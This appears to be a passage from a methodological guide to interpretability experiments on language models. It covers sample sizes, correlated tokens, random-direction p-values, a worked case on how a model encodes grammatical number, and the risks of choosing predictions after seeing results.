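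Researchers also need a positive control, an intervention that should obviously succeed, to show that their standard can be met. Luo and colleagues steered models to continue English text in French. This steering passed the full set of tests in both Qwen and DeepSeek, but it no longer passed in either model under slightly more cautious statistics.

### How many prompts are enough?

If the change in a logit has a standard deviation of s across prompts, the average over n prompts has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.96s/√n. To get a margin of m, a researcher therefore needs

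n = (1.96s/m)²

With s = 1.5 logits, a margin of 0.3 logits requires about 96 prompts, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 864. A small pilot on other prompts can give an estimate of s.

The margin of error should be clearly smaller than the tolerance. The result is a match if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, and a mismatch if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the check is inconclusive and needs more prompts.

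Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so counting them separately overstates the sample size. Suppose a researcher measures 20 tokens in each of 50 texts, and the effects within a text have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 149 independent ones. Adding texts would help more than measuring more tokens in each text.

Many components matter on only a few tokens. If a head matters on 2 per cent of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them, and an effect of −2 logits on those 20 becomes −0.04 when averaged over the whole sample. Researchers can instead choose tokens by the head's direct effect in the unaltered model, as Rushing and Nanda did. This is safe if they fix the rule in advance, but the result then applies only to such tokens. Selecting the tokens that changed most after the intervention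 would guarantee a large effect.

Dividing self-repair by the direct effect on each token is risky because a few tokens with small direct effects can dominate the average. For example, if the direct effect is 0.01 logits and the repair is 0.05, the ratio is 500 per cent. Averaging both quantities in logits before dividing avoids this.

Even in a large sample, the average can hide prompts that move the wrong way. In the flattery experiment, seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way by at least 1.5 logits.

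The number of random directions matters too, because it limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and correcting for three comparisons raises it to 3/101, or about 0.03. No steering vector could have passed at the 1 per cent level, however well it worked. Luo and colleagues found they needed at least 299 directions.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses a noun's grammatical number to choose between "are" and "is" after prompts like "The keys near the door". At layer 12, activations for plural prompts lie 4 units along a direction u from the midpoint between singular and plural. A group of neurons in layer 20, here called the readers, responds to this displacement by making "are" more likely than "is".

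The researcher first makes small changes along u on practice prompts, while freezing the final normalisation and every later component except the readers. Each unit removed lowers the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 0.5, so erasing all 4 units should lower it by 2.0. The researcher writes down a predicted change of −2.0, with a tolerance of 0.5, and predicts no change in the model's answers to arithmetic questions.

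On 100 held-out prompts, with all components free to respond, the average change is −0.6 logits. The standard deviation is 1.5, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.3, outside the tolerated range of −2.5 to −1.5. The researcher has to explain the 1.4-logit gap between the average and the predicted −2. The table shows which results would point to each possible cause.

| Cause | Logit change at zero strength | Units left along u | Refitted probe at layer 12 | Change in the readers' contribution | Logit change with other later components frozen |
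|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement fault | +1.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Incomplete erasure | 0 | 2.8 | works | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Saturation | 0 | 0 | fails | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 0 | fails | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A measurement fault could arise if the altered run used a slightly different prompt format that favours "are" by 1.4 logits. Compared with the zero-strength run, the erasure did lower the logit by 2.0. The researcher should fix the fault before interpreting the other columns.

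In the incomplete erasure case, the researcher removed a probe's direction, which differs from u. This removed only 1.2 of the 4 units, and 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Saturation means that the readers' contribution stopped falling before the erasure was complete. If they add only 0.6 to the preference for "are" on plural prompts, their contribution reaches zero after the first 1.2 units, and removing the other 2.8 changes nothing. The practice changes were too small to reveal this. To confirm it without trying another erasure strength, the researcher can repeat a small change along u on the erased activations, where each unit should now change the logit by 0 instead of 0.5.

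Suppose the results match the last row. Rushing and Nanda's method then divides the repair among its sources:

self-repair = change from later heads + change from later MLPs + change from normalisation

In this example, the three terms other than the readers' own predicted change might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. If two heads supply the 0.9, freezing both should move the total from −0.6 to about −1.5. If the total stays near −0.6, other components have taken over from the frozen heads, and the researcher has to freeze a larger group. The reverse test is to insert the two heads' post-erasure outputs into an otherwise unaltered run, which should raise the preference for "are" by about 0.9.

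The heads might still be reacting to an unnatural activation rather than to the missing information about number. Prompts like "The sheep near the door" can test this, because "sheep" can be singular or plural, so the activation should lie near the midpoint without any intervention. If the two heads also contribute more to "are" on these prompts than on clearly plural ones, an unnatural activation is a less likely explanation. Otherwise, the repair may be an artifact of the erasure.

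### Choosing the prediction after the result

A researcher could have reported the same −0.6 as a success by choosing the prediction after seeing the result. A first-order estimate that lets every later component respond might have come out near −0.6, and the researcher could have presented it as the prediction. The researcher could also choose the layer, the prompts, the intervention strength and the behavioural score after seeing results. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 64 per cent.

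Luo and colleagues fixed their thresholds, number of random directions and stopping rules before they saw the relevant results. They thought of comparing the cosines only afterwards. They labelled that analysis as an addition and left the original verdict of failure unchanged.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) also set its criteria before each stage and published a list of results that failed. One was a relationship between the strength of a correlation in the data and a model's errors. It appeared in 10 test worlds, but in 50 worlds the average correlation was 0.770 in one group and 0.729 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

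A researcher who finds an explanation after seeing the result should test it on new data. In the worked case, the researcher picked the two heads because they changed most on those 100 prompts, so part of their apparent 0.9 is probably luck. The researcher should write down 0.9 as a new prediction, with its own tolerance, and then freeze the heads on unused prompts.
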